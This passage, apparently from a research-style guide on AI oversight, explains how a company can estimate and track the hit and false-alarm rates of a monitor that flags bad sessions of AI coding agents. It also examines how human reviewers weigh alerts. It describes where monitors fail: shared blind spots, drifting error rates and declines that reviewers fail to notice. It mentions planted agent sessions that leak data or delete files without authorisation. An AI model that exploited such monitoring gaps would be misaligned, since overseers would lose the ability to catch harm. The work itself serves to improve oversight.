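A company can usually measure F in a new deployment long before it has enough bad cases to measure H, so it can also use the link between H and F across past deployments to estimate H. A high F suggests a high H if past deployments differed mainly in the monitor's criterion, but a low H if they differed mainly in how hard the cases were. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI systems that look for lesions around the roots of teeth, found the second pattern in seven studies, where systems with more false alarms also tended to miss more lesions. The average hit rate was 88% and the average false-alarm rate was 15%. By the review's estimates, a new clinic with a false-alarm rate of 30% should expect a hit rate of about 81%. Seven studies give only a rough idea of such a link, but a company that assumed a difference in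 criterion would have raised its estimate of H instead of lowering it.

A company can test its predictions by leaving out one past deployment at a time and predicting its results from the others. Riley and colleagues did this with studies of a blood test that predicts a complication of thyroid surgery. The true number of cases was between 0.33 and 1.92 times the predicted number when they used the other studies' average base rate, and between 0.58 and 1.33 times when they used each study's own. For the ear thermometers, using the local base rate made little difference.

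### If there are several monitors and no labels

Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that researchers can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without knowing who is ill, by giving both tests to everyone in two populations with different base rates of illness. The method is a latent-class model, which assumes that every case belongs to one of two hidden groups, here the ill and the healthy.

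The method works only if the data provide at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. With two monitors, each session has four possible results: both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of sessions with each result add up to 100%, so each deployment provides three independent numbers. Two deployments provide six, just enough to estimate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each monitor and a base rate for each deployment. In general, R monitors in S deployments provide (2^R − 1)S numbers for 2R + S unknowns.

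| Monitors | Deployments | Independent numbers observed | Unknown rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 8 |

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second were infected, so disagreements between the tests came mostly from false alarms in the school district and mostly from misses at the sanatorium. The estimated miss rates for the two tests were 3.4% and 3.1%. The study that supplied the sanatorium data also reported results for 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them, close to the model's estimates.

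With two monitors, the method assumes that their error rates are the same in both deployments, which a company entering a new deployment would doubt. With three monitors, a single deployment provides enough information, so this assumption is unnecessary. Both versions assume that the monitors' errors are independent once the true status of a case is fixed. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Language models are much more alike and often miss the same cases, as Tan and colleagues found with AI-generated images.

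When monitors miss the same bad sessions, their estimated hit rates are too high. Suppose that 20 of the invented company's 50 bad sessions look just like harmless ones to every monitor, and that each monitor catches 90% of the other 30. The latent-class model will count the 20 as harmless and estimate a hit rate of 90%, when the true rate is about 55%. It will fit the data perfectly, so neither more sessions nor a better statistical test would reveal the mistake.

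Shared false alarms distort the estimates more when bad sessions are rare. Suppose that each monitor flags 80% of the 50 bad sessions, 80% of another 100 that look just as bad but are harmless, and 1.2% of the rest, so its overall F is the usual 2%. The model will put all 150 suspicious sessions in the "bad" group. Its estimated base rate will be 1.5%, three times the true rate, and it will estimate that half of a monitor's alerts are real, when the true share is 17%. The model identifies sessions on which monitors tend to agree, so a person must read some of them to determine whether they are bad.

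The method also needs a lot of data to measure a low false-alarm rate. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a study of a tuberculosis test for cattle, simulated a test with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With 50,000 samples from two populations, the method could estimate the hit rate to within about 5 percentage points, but the false-alarm rate only to within about 0.4 percentage points. A positive result would have a true weight of 700, but the estimate would be consistent with any weight above about 140. Latent-class estimates are therefore best used as a check on the rates from the company's labelled trials. If the two differ greatly, at least one set of assumptions is wrong.

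### What a small local sample can add

Reviewers in a new deployment read alerts anyway, and their findings give a good estimate of F. Suppose the monitor has flagged 500 of 10,000 sessions, and reviewers read a random sample of 50 alerts and find that 10 are real. About 400 of the 500 alerts are then false, so F is about 4%. The 95% interval for the share of real alerts is wide, from 11% to 33%, but the interval for F is only 3.4% to 4.5%, because the company already knows the total number of alerts. These 50 labels are enough to show that F has doubled. If H is still 0.80, the base rate is about 1.25%, a third of the Rogan-Gladen estimate that used the old F.

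The company can then combine local results with its earlier estimate. How much the earlier estimate should count depends on how much the true rate varies between deployments. If it has an average of m and a standard deviation of s, and a beta distribution describes the variation, the past is worth about this many local trials:

m(1 − m)/s² − 1

Suppose F has averaged 2% across past deployments, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Those deployments then count as much as about 99 harmless cases from the new one, even if the company ran 10,000 trials in each. If the hit rate H has averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 15 points, they count as much as only about six local bad cases. If the monitor then catches 5 of the first 10 known bad cases in the new deployment, the combined estimate of H is (0.8 × 6 + 5)/(6 + 10), or about 61%, with the ten local cases given more weight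 than all the past deployments together.

Another way to use a local sample is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Reviewers label a random sample of sessions, both flagged and silent. The company uses the sample to find out by how much the monitor's flag rate differs from the true base rate, and applies that difference to all the sessions:

base rate ≈ flag rate among all sessions + (share bad − share flagged) in the labelled sample

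This works whatever H and F are, so it avoids the assumption behind the Rogan-Gladen correction, but the sample has to come from the new deployment. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the labelled cases have a different base rate. Suppose the invented company used old trials in which half of the sessions were bad. The monitor would flag 41% of all the trial sessions, nine points fewer than were bad. The company would then add nine points to its flag rate of 2.4% and estimate a base rate of 11.4%, when the true rate is 0.5%.

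A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the monitor's output only as much influence as it deserves:

base rate ≈ share bad in the sample + λ × (flag rate among all sessions − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 removes the monitor's influence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the best λ and for the variance of each method. It also proves that with random local labels, even the original method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. The table uses these formulas to show how many random labels, used without the monitor, would be as informative as 1,000 labels used with it. It assumes the monitor has an H of 0.80 and has checked a practically unlimited number of sessions.

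| Base rate | F | Rogan-Gladen correction | Prediction-powered inference | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 150 | 240 | 1,150 |
| 5% | 2% | 1,090 | 1,640 | 2,090 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 1,770 | 2,490 | 2,770 |

In the invented company's original deployment, shown in the first row, the first two methods do worse than ignoring the monitor. False alarms outnumber bad sessions four to one, so correcting for them adds more uncertainty than the monitor's output removes. The tuned version gains 15% at best, and slightly less in practice because the company must estimate λ from a sample with about five bad sessions. The methods help much more when bad sessions are common or false alarms are very rare. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat the same number of human labels used alone.

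In Fiedler's biology comparison, the tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8. When a judge's J is near zero, its verdicts carry so little information that no correction method is reliable.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise method that estimates the base rate, H and F together from a small labelled sample and many unlabelled cases, but keeps H and F within ranges that the labelled sample makes plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all cases alike. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and the gains were largest when labels were few. The estimates are biased if the true rates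 lie outside the ranges. A company could take the ranges from its past deployments instead, but if F had risen above its range, the method would count some of the extra false alarms as bad sessions.

All these samples measure the base rate or F much better than H, because they contain few bad cases. To estimate H, the company still needs bad cases made with the new deployment's own agents and tools, either planted or from the other sources described earlier.

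### Noticing that an estimate is out of date

An estimate that was right in the first month can become wrong without anyone noticing. The company could label a few cases every day and recalculate, but an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a single look at the data. Someone who checks it after every new label, and reports a change as soon as it excludes the old rate, will eventually report one even if nothing has changed.

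*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds that remain valid however often someone checks them. Its method tracks a model's average error rate since deployment and raises an alarm when the lower bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The company sets in advance the chance that the method ever raises a false alarm. At each step, the method uses one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. Another model labels those 15, and the method corrects for that model's mistakes with prediction-powered inference.

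In one experiment, a small language model answered questions, and the researchers gave it harder ones from step 200 onwards. Its average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, about 220 labels after the limit was passed. A version that used only the labelled cases needed about 30 more labels and raised its alarm at step 530. With GPT-4.1, a better labelling model, the method raised the alarm at about step 450. In a similar experiment with images, a method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test.

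The method averages the error rate since the start, so it takes longer to detect a rise after a long good record. Suppose a monitor's error rate jumps from 2% to 10%, and the company tolerates an average of 3%. The average passes 3% after 143 more steps if the jump follows 1,000 steps at 2%, but after about 1,430 if it follows 10,000. A company should therefore restart the average regularly, and whenever it knows that something has changed.

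A monitor's overall error rate is also a poor measure to track, because it can barely change when H falls sharply. If the invented monitor's misses tripled, from 10 to 30 in 10,000 sessions, H would fall from 80% to 40%, but the overall error rate would rise only from 2.1% to 2.3%. The flag rate wouldn't reliably reveal the drop either. Alerts would fall from 239 to 219, and with a standard deviation of about 15, a change of that size could easily be chance. A week with more than about 285 alerts would be a clear sign of change, most likely in F or the base rate, and reading some of the alerts would show which.

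To notice a fall in H, the company can plant bad cases regularly and keep a running score. Suppose it wants to detect a fall from 80% to 60%. A miss is twice as likely after the fall as before (0.4/0.2), and a hit is three quarters as likely (0.6/0.8). The score starts at 1, doubles with each miss and shrinks by a quarter with each hit. If the company raises the alarm when the score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long H stays at 80%. If H has been 60% from the start, the alarm comes after about 30 planted cases on average.

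A long good record also makes this score slower to detect a fall in H. After 100 planted cases at the old hit rate, the score will typically have fallen to about one ten-thousandth, and detecting a later fall would take almost 90 extra cases. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1 solves this, but the company then has to accept an occasional false alarm. With a limit of 200 instead of 20, false alarms come at least 200 planted cases apart on average, and the company detects a fall to 60% after roughly 50 cases.

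### Changes that call for new trials

The company makes many of the changes itself, so it doesn't have to wait for an alarm before updating the estimate. Fiedler distinguishes between replacing the judge and replacing the model it judges. The company can test a new judge on the existing labelled cases, with no new work for people. A new model produces different answers, so the old labels may not show how well the judge handles them.

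The same distinction applies to monitors:

| Change | What may be wrong | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| New monitor, prompt, threshold or output format | H and F | Run the new version on stored labelled cases |
| New monitored model | H, F and base rate | Label a sample of its first alerts and plant cases made with the new model |
| New tools, tasks or users | H, F, base rate and coverage | Check which actions the monitor sees, then label and plant cases as for a new model |
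| Sudden change in the flag rate | F or base rate | Read a random sample of alerts |
| A bad case of a new kind | H | Add similar cases to the trials |

Until the new results arrive, the company should treat a changed deployment as a new one and widen the ranges around its estimates. In the example where past experience of H counted as much as six bad cases, a reviewer whose agents have just switched to a new model should give the old hit rate no more weight than six new trials.

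Stored cases become less useful as models and tasks change. A new monitor may do well on them but badly on current work. If the company records which model and deployment produced each case, it can calculate H and F separately for the most recent cases and check whether these rates differ from those for the older ones. It can also use the records to estimate how much the rates vary between deployments, and therefore how much weight to give past trials when estimating the rates for the next deployment.

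## Do reviewers use alerts well, and what should they be told?

A company that knows its monitor's error rates can calculate how much weight an alert deserves. This helps only if reviewers give alerts that weight, and in most experiments people give them too little.

Bartlett and McCarley measured the shortfall in three experiments with 113 adults. Each person judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because only about 52% of the dots had the dominant colour. People judged 100 images alone and 100 with an automated aid, which gave its verdict just before each image appeared. The aid had a d' of 3, and the researchers told people it was right 93% of the time. After each image, people learned whether their own answer was correct.

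| What the aid showed | Gain in d' from the aid | Shortfall in d' from the best use of a yes-or-no aid |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and strength of evidence | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Verdict only | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Verdict and strength of evidence, with points for correct answers | 0.58 | 0.66 |

In all three experiments, people were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid. They would have done better by copying the aid every time. With the best thresholds, a typical participant could have reached about 95%.

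People shifted their thresholds in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The average threshold was −0.54 after one verdict and +0.60 after the other, when the best values were −1.19 and +1.19. This doesn't explain the whole loss, because the standard model predicts that people would have been right about 93% of the time if everyone had made exactly half the best shift. Differences between people probably account for some of the rest. Bartlett and McCarley also fitted a model in which each person settles disagreements by deferring to the aid with a fixed probability. It fitted about as well, and people's probabilities were spread evenly from never deferring to always deferring. A company therefore can't assume that a given reviewer uses alerts the way the average reviewer does.

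The strength of evidence made no detectable difference, although in theory it should have helped a great deal. People may have ignored it to save effort. They also knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, not how much more likely. But a clearer display might not solve the problem. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley changed how the aid presented its judgements, and people depended on it no more than before.

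Graded alarms may even do harm. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), students searched baggage images with an aid that gave either two kinds of message or four. When the aid was right 90% of the time, students reached a d' of 1.87 with four kinds of message, which was worse than with two and below the 2.56 the aid achieved alone. But only six people worked with that aid, and earlier studies disagree about whether graded alarms help. The invented company would be safer using its monitor's scores to sort the queue, since reviewers would then benefit from the scores without interpreting them.

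### Better aids, larger losses

People miss more of an aid's potential benefit when the aid is more accurate. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's judgements, but people fell far short of the best results possible with them. The 60% aid could improve judgements so little that people who mostly ignored it were still close to the best result possible with it.

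*Leaving money on the table* repeated this finding with 127 people and also varied the task's difficulty. People fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They should have depended on the aid more in both situations, but didn't increase their dependence enough.

One reason may be that people don't notice when they need help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The share of defects they detected varied widely between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but these checks didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. A reviewer who feels equally sure about every session has no reason to rely more on the monitor in difficult ones.

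More realistic tasks don't necessarily make people better at using an aid. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people looked for knives in X-ray images with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They did about as well as someone who flips a coin whenever they disagree with the aid, and worse than people did with the coloured dots.

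### Reviewers who follow the monitor

The opposite risk appears in a setting closer to AI monitoring. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company checks AI-generated video ads for online shops. AI judges flag possible problems, such as a suitcase with a wheel in the wrong place, and reviewers accept or reject each finding. On 60 ads, most reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see the judges' findings. Two reviewers who saw the same ads without the findings marked it as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of them reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

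Either the findings helped reviewers see real defects, or reviewers accepted findings that were wrong. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings, but only 46% of its flags were right on 120 scenes from other ads, which people had labelled without seeing its output. The difference suggests that reviewers trusted the judge too much, but Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the reviewed ads probably contained more defects, since the judge flagged 70% of their scenes and only 47% of the labelled ones.

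On the labelled scenes, the judge caught about 26 of 29 defective scenes and flagged about a third of the good ones. If those rates also held for the reviewed ads, the Rogan-Gladen correction implies that about 84% of its flags there were right, and reviewers accepted too few. If instead defects were as common in those ads as in the labelled scenes, at most 35% of the flags were right, and reviewers accepted far too many. People who had not seen the findings could settle the question by labelling a random sample of the flagged scenes.

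Reviewers probably assessed at least some of the findings on their merits. They rejected 153 of the 187 flags from the judge that checked pronunciation, and they found most of the script problems themselves. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled text on a product but only 61% of those about its shape, colour or markings.

The findings may also have kept reviewers attentive. One reviewer saw the ads both with and without the findings. Without them, this person marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads but 12% in the last 20, and the typical time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With them, the same person marked about as many scenes at the end as at the start. This is only one person's record, but it suggests that alerts can affect how carefully someone reads as well as where they set their threshold.

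### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Researchers distinguish two ways of trusting a monitor, compliance (acting on its alerts) and reliance (assuming nothing is wrong when it raises no alert). In principle, compliance should depend only on the predictive value of an alert, and reliance only on the predictive value of the absence of an alert.

People don't keep compliance and reliance separate. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red cue for "threat" and a green one for "no threat". The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how far each cue moved a student's threshold from where it was without cues.

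| What the researchers varied | What they held constant | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Green cues right 75% or 95% of the time | Red cues right 90% of the time | No detectable change in compliance |
| Red cues right 75% or 95% of the time | Green cues right 90% of the time | No reliance on green cues when red cues were right only 75% of the time |

False alarms therefore made people distrust silence as well, even though silence was as trustworthy as before. Misses did not make them distrust alerts. Earlier experiments with aids that made only one kind of error had found the same asymmetry. Both kinds of error should have been equally visible to these students, who saw a cue every time and learned after every image whether they had been right, so the asymmetry is unlikely to arise because people notice false alarms more easily. People may instead fear missing a threat and stop trusting silence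 as soon as they have any doubt about the system. Each comparison involved only about 30 students, so a small effect of misses on compliance could have gone unnoticed.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers often set alarm thresholds very low, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing anything dangerous. Most alarms then turn out to be false, so people trust the system less and respond more slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. It doesn't always appear. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving studies in which people complied about equally often with warning systems that had different false-alarm rates.

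At the invented company, only 17% of alerts are real, far below the 75% at which the students stopped trusting green cues. If its reviewers react the same way, they will ignore the monitor's silence, although silence cuts the risk to about a fifth of what it was. They might then read silent sessions when they could be checking alerts. Raising the monitor's threshold would make alerts more believable, but the monitor would miss more. The company would lose less by telling reviewers in advance that most alerts will be false and that this is no reason to distrust silence.

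### Which figures to give reviewers

A company could describe the same monitor by its error rates, its predictive values or its overall accuracy. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared these three descriptions in an experiment with 60 people at the University of Michigan. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while looking for people in drone photos. They could see only one task at a time, so they lost points on the joystick task whenever they looked at the photos. An automated detector gave a spoken "Danger" alert when it found a threat and otherwise stayed silent. Threats appeared in 30% of trials.

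Each person worked with both a weaker detector (d' of 1.5) and a stronger one (d' of 3) but saw only one kind of figure. The table shows how often people left a silent trial unchecked and their average score per trial, out of 15. The correct-rejection rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector leaves unflagged, or 1 − F.

| Figures shown | Weaker detector: figures | Silence left unchecked | Score | Stronger detector: figures | Silence left unchecked | Score |
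|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 10.6 | 90% | 80% | 12.2 |
| Predictive values of alert and silence | 54% and 92% | 84% | 11.0 | 78% and 97% | 91% | 12.2 |
| Hit rate and correct-rejection rate | 87% and 69% | 38% | 9.9 | 93% and 89% | 60% | 11.4 |

People who saw the hit and correct-rejection rates checked trials without an alert most often and had the lowest scores. They found about as many threats as the others but did worse at the joystick task. To use their figures, they would have had to estimate how common threats were and then apply Bayes' rule, which most people find hard. Someone who knows that 97% of trials without an alert contain no threat can use that figure directly.

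Du and colleagues treat the predictive value of silence as the ideal share of silent trials to leave unchecked. That benchmark is doubtful because people couldn't tell silent trials apart before checking them, so the best policy was to check all of them or none, depending on whether checking was worth the effort. The scores are better evidence that predictive values helped.

The type of figure made no clear difference to compliance. After an alert from the stronger detector, people reported a threat without checking only about half the time, whichever figures they had seen. Some said they found the joystick task boring and preferred to look at the photos. Checking after an alert would be acceptable at a company that wants reviewers to read flagged sessions before acting.

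Overall accuracy did almost as well as predictive values in this experiment, but it would be a poor figure to give reviewers of an AI monitor's alerts. A reviewer told only that the invented monitor is 97.9% accurate could easily conclude that its alerts are nearly always right.

False-alarm rates have their own difficulties. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An aid with a d' of 2 marked possible mines. In one block of trials it flagged 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines, and in another it flagged 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told half of the participants about the change.

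People who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the aid more. Their overall readiness to report a mine also stayed about the same, while people who did not know it reported more mines when the aid reported more. But knowing the rate did not help people tell mines from other objects. The aid hardly helped either, since people were right 81% to 82% of the time with it and 84% in the second of two blocks without it.

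The steadier threshold may not have been an improvement, although Knocton and colleagues consider it one because mines were equally common in both blocks. When the aid began raising alerts more readily, the weight of an alert fell from 6.5 to about 3.8, and silence became about twice as reassuring. Reviewers should have adjusted to both changes, and a single measure of their overall readiness can't show whether they did.

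The instructions were also misleading. The researchers told people to expect a false alarm on 24% of the trials, but the false alarm rate was 24% only among trials without a mine. Among all trials, it was 12%. If researchers can mix up the two, reviewers probably will too. A statement such as "40 of the last 239 alerts were real" makes this mistake much less likely. Du and colleagues note that people also reason more accurately with counts like these than with percentages.

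However, a predictive value applies at only one base rate. In the Michigan experiment, 78% of the stronger detector's alerts were real. If threats had appeared in 1% of trials instead of 30%, only about 8% of its alerts would have been. A company therefore has to calculate separate predictive values for each deployment and update them when the base rate changes. It can keep H and F on record for this purpose without showing them to reviewers.

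### Would reviewers notice if the monitor got worse?

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. The aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time during training. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, without any announcement. Participants checked each of its answers and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

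After 40 screens, reliability had to fall by about 10 points before a typical participant was as likely as not to have reported it. After 100 screens, a fall of 2.5 points was enough if the aid had started at 75%, and 4.6 points if it had started at 90%. It might seem that a good record makes people worse at noticing decline. But the fitted model also gives the chance of a report when nothing had changed:

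| Reliability during training | Reported a decline by screen 100 when there was none | Reported a decline by screen 100 after a fall of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% |

Treating these as false-alarm and hit rates gives a d' of about 1.0 for the less reliable aid and 1.5 for the more reliable one. People with the more reliable aid were therefore better at recognising a decline, but they wanted more evidence before reporting it. Their task was also easier in one respect, because a fall from 90% to 85% increases errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% increases them by only a fifth.

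Reviewers of an AI monitor's alerts would find a decline much harder to notice. The participants knew that a decline was possible, watched for it and checked every answer. Reviewers who read only alerts never see what the monitor misses, so they could notice at most a large rise in false alarms. The company should make it easy to report such a rise.

### Keeping the judgements apart

If people weigh AI advice badly, a company could stop giving it to them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person judges the case independently and breaks the tie.

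Berger and colleagues tested this rule on ten existing data sets, with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They simulated the procedure by combining answers that people had given without AI advice, then compared the results with those of people who had received it. The rule was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall.

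Most of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received the AI's advice changed their minds in only 34% of these cases, while independent tiebreakers agreed with the AI in 71%. Advice worked better than tiebreakers when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, because people kept their own answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The tiebreaker rule still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

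The rule works only if people are good at the task. Let h be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right. If everyone's mistakes are unrelated, the rule amounts to a majority vote of two people and the AI:

accuracy = h² + 2ah(1 − h)

This rule is better than the AI alone only if the square of a person's odds of being right is greater than the AI's odds. People who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so the rule improves on any AI with odds below 16 to 1, which is an accuracy of about 94%. If people are right only 60% of the time, it improves only on an AI that is right less than about 69% of the time. The rule did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. Those three all used a data set of hotel reviews, in which people could barely tell which reviews were fake and the AI was right 87%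 of the time.

It also takes more work. A second person had to judge 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. The bigger problem for the invented company is that the rule requires a person to read every session before the first comparison, and the company's reviewers can't read 10,000 sessions.

The company could apply the rule to the 239 flagged sessions alone. Each already has one "bad" vote from the monitor, so it counts as bad if either reviewer agrees. Suppose each reviewer has a d' of 1.5 and an unbiased threshold, and their mistakes are unrelated. One reviewer would confirm 31 of the 40 bad sessions and 45 of the 199 harmless ones. Under the rule, two reviewers would confirm 38 bad sessions and 80 harmless ones, and the second would need to read only the 163 sessions that the first judged harmless. Leaving aside reviewers' time, the second reading is worthwhile only if a miss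 is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. The rule gives the monitor's vote the same weight as a reviewer's, even though five out of six of its alerts are false. A company that knows the error rates can do better by collecting separate judgements and multiplying their likelihood ratios, with an adjustment for shared mistakes.

The video ads suggest another drawback of keeping alerts from reviewers, because an alert can show them where to look. In scenes that several people reviewed, 26 of the 29 product problems that the judge had not flagged had a mark from only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 that it had flagged. Agarwaal and colleagues infer that reviewers easily overlook a defect but agree on it once someone points it out. Some of that agreement may come from people following the judge. But if the inference is even partly right, a tiebreaker who hasn't seen the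 alert would overlook many of the same defects and vote against correct alerts.

A reasonable compromise is to have reviewers record a first judgement before they see the monitor's explanation, then let them revise it after reading the explanation. If the two judgements differ, a second reviewer can decide. The first judgements also give the company independent labels, which it needs anyway to measure the monitor.

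### What these experiments leave open

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that take a few seconds and have clear answers, whereas a reviewer may spend many minutes on one agent's session and never find out whether the verdict was right. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes research on AI oversight in general for consisting mostly of arguments without data and controlled studies of artificial tasks. Anthropic's 1,053 testers did more realistic work, but they saw no alerts.

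The frequency of targets matters even more. Half of the images contained a target in the digit and mine experiments, and 30% did in Zhou's and the Michigan study. The baggage study varied how common knives were and found similar results throughout, which is mildly reassuring. But none of these experiments had targets so rare that five out of six alerts were wrong.

At such base rates, the same tendency to adjust too little could make people trust alerts too much. Bartlett and McCarley cite evidence that people also adjust too little to how common signals are. Suppose misses and false alarms are equally bad for the reviewer with a d' of 1.5 at the invented company. The rarity of bad sessions should raise this reviewer's threshold a long way, and an alert should lower it most of the way back, to +1.07. A reviewer who made only half of each adjustment would have a threshold of about +0.53 and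 would confirm about 20 of the 199 false alarms instead of 7. The finding that people underuse good aids may therefore not apply to reviewers of rare events, so a company should test its own reviewers with planted sessions, some flagged and some not.

### A sample note

The note below gives reviewers at the invented company both predictive values, as counts where possible. In this example, reviewers read all 239 alerts from one month. The company also planted 50 bad sessions, and the monitor flagged 40 of them. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from those two results.

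> We tested the monitor from 2 to 27 November 2026 on 10,000 sessions of the internal coding agents, and these figures apply only to those agents. If the monitor flags a session, there is about a 1 in 6 chance that it is bad. We read all 239 flagged sessions and found 40 bad ones, and the long-run figure is probably between 13 and 22 in every 100 alerts. Most alerts will be false even when the monitor is working normally. If the monitor checks a session and does not flag it, the chance that it is bad is about 1 in 1,000, and probably between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500, compared with about 1 in 200 without the monitor. We are less sure of the figures for unflagged sessions because they depend on 50 bad sessions that we planted. Those covered data leaks and unauthorised deletions, and we have not tested other kinds of harm. The monitor does not check edits to files inside the project folder, so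 the lack of an alert is no evidence that those edits are safe. You should read each flagged session and write down your own judgement before you open the monitor's explanation. The 1 in 6 chance already takes the alert into account, so you should not count the alert again. These figures expire on 26 February 2027, or sooner if we change the agents' model or tools, the monitor or its threshold. Please tell the monitoring team if false alarms seem to have become more common.
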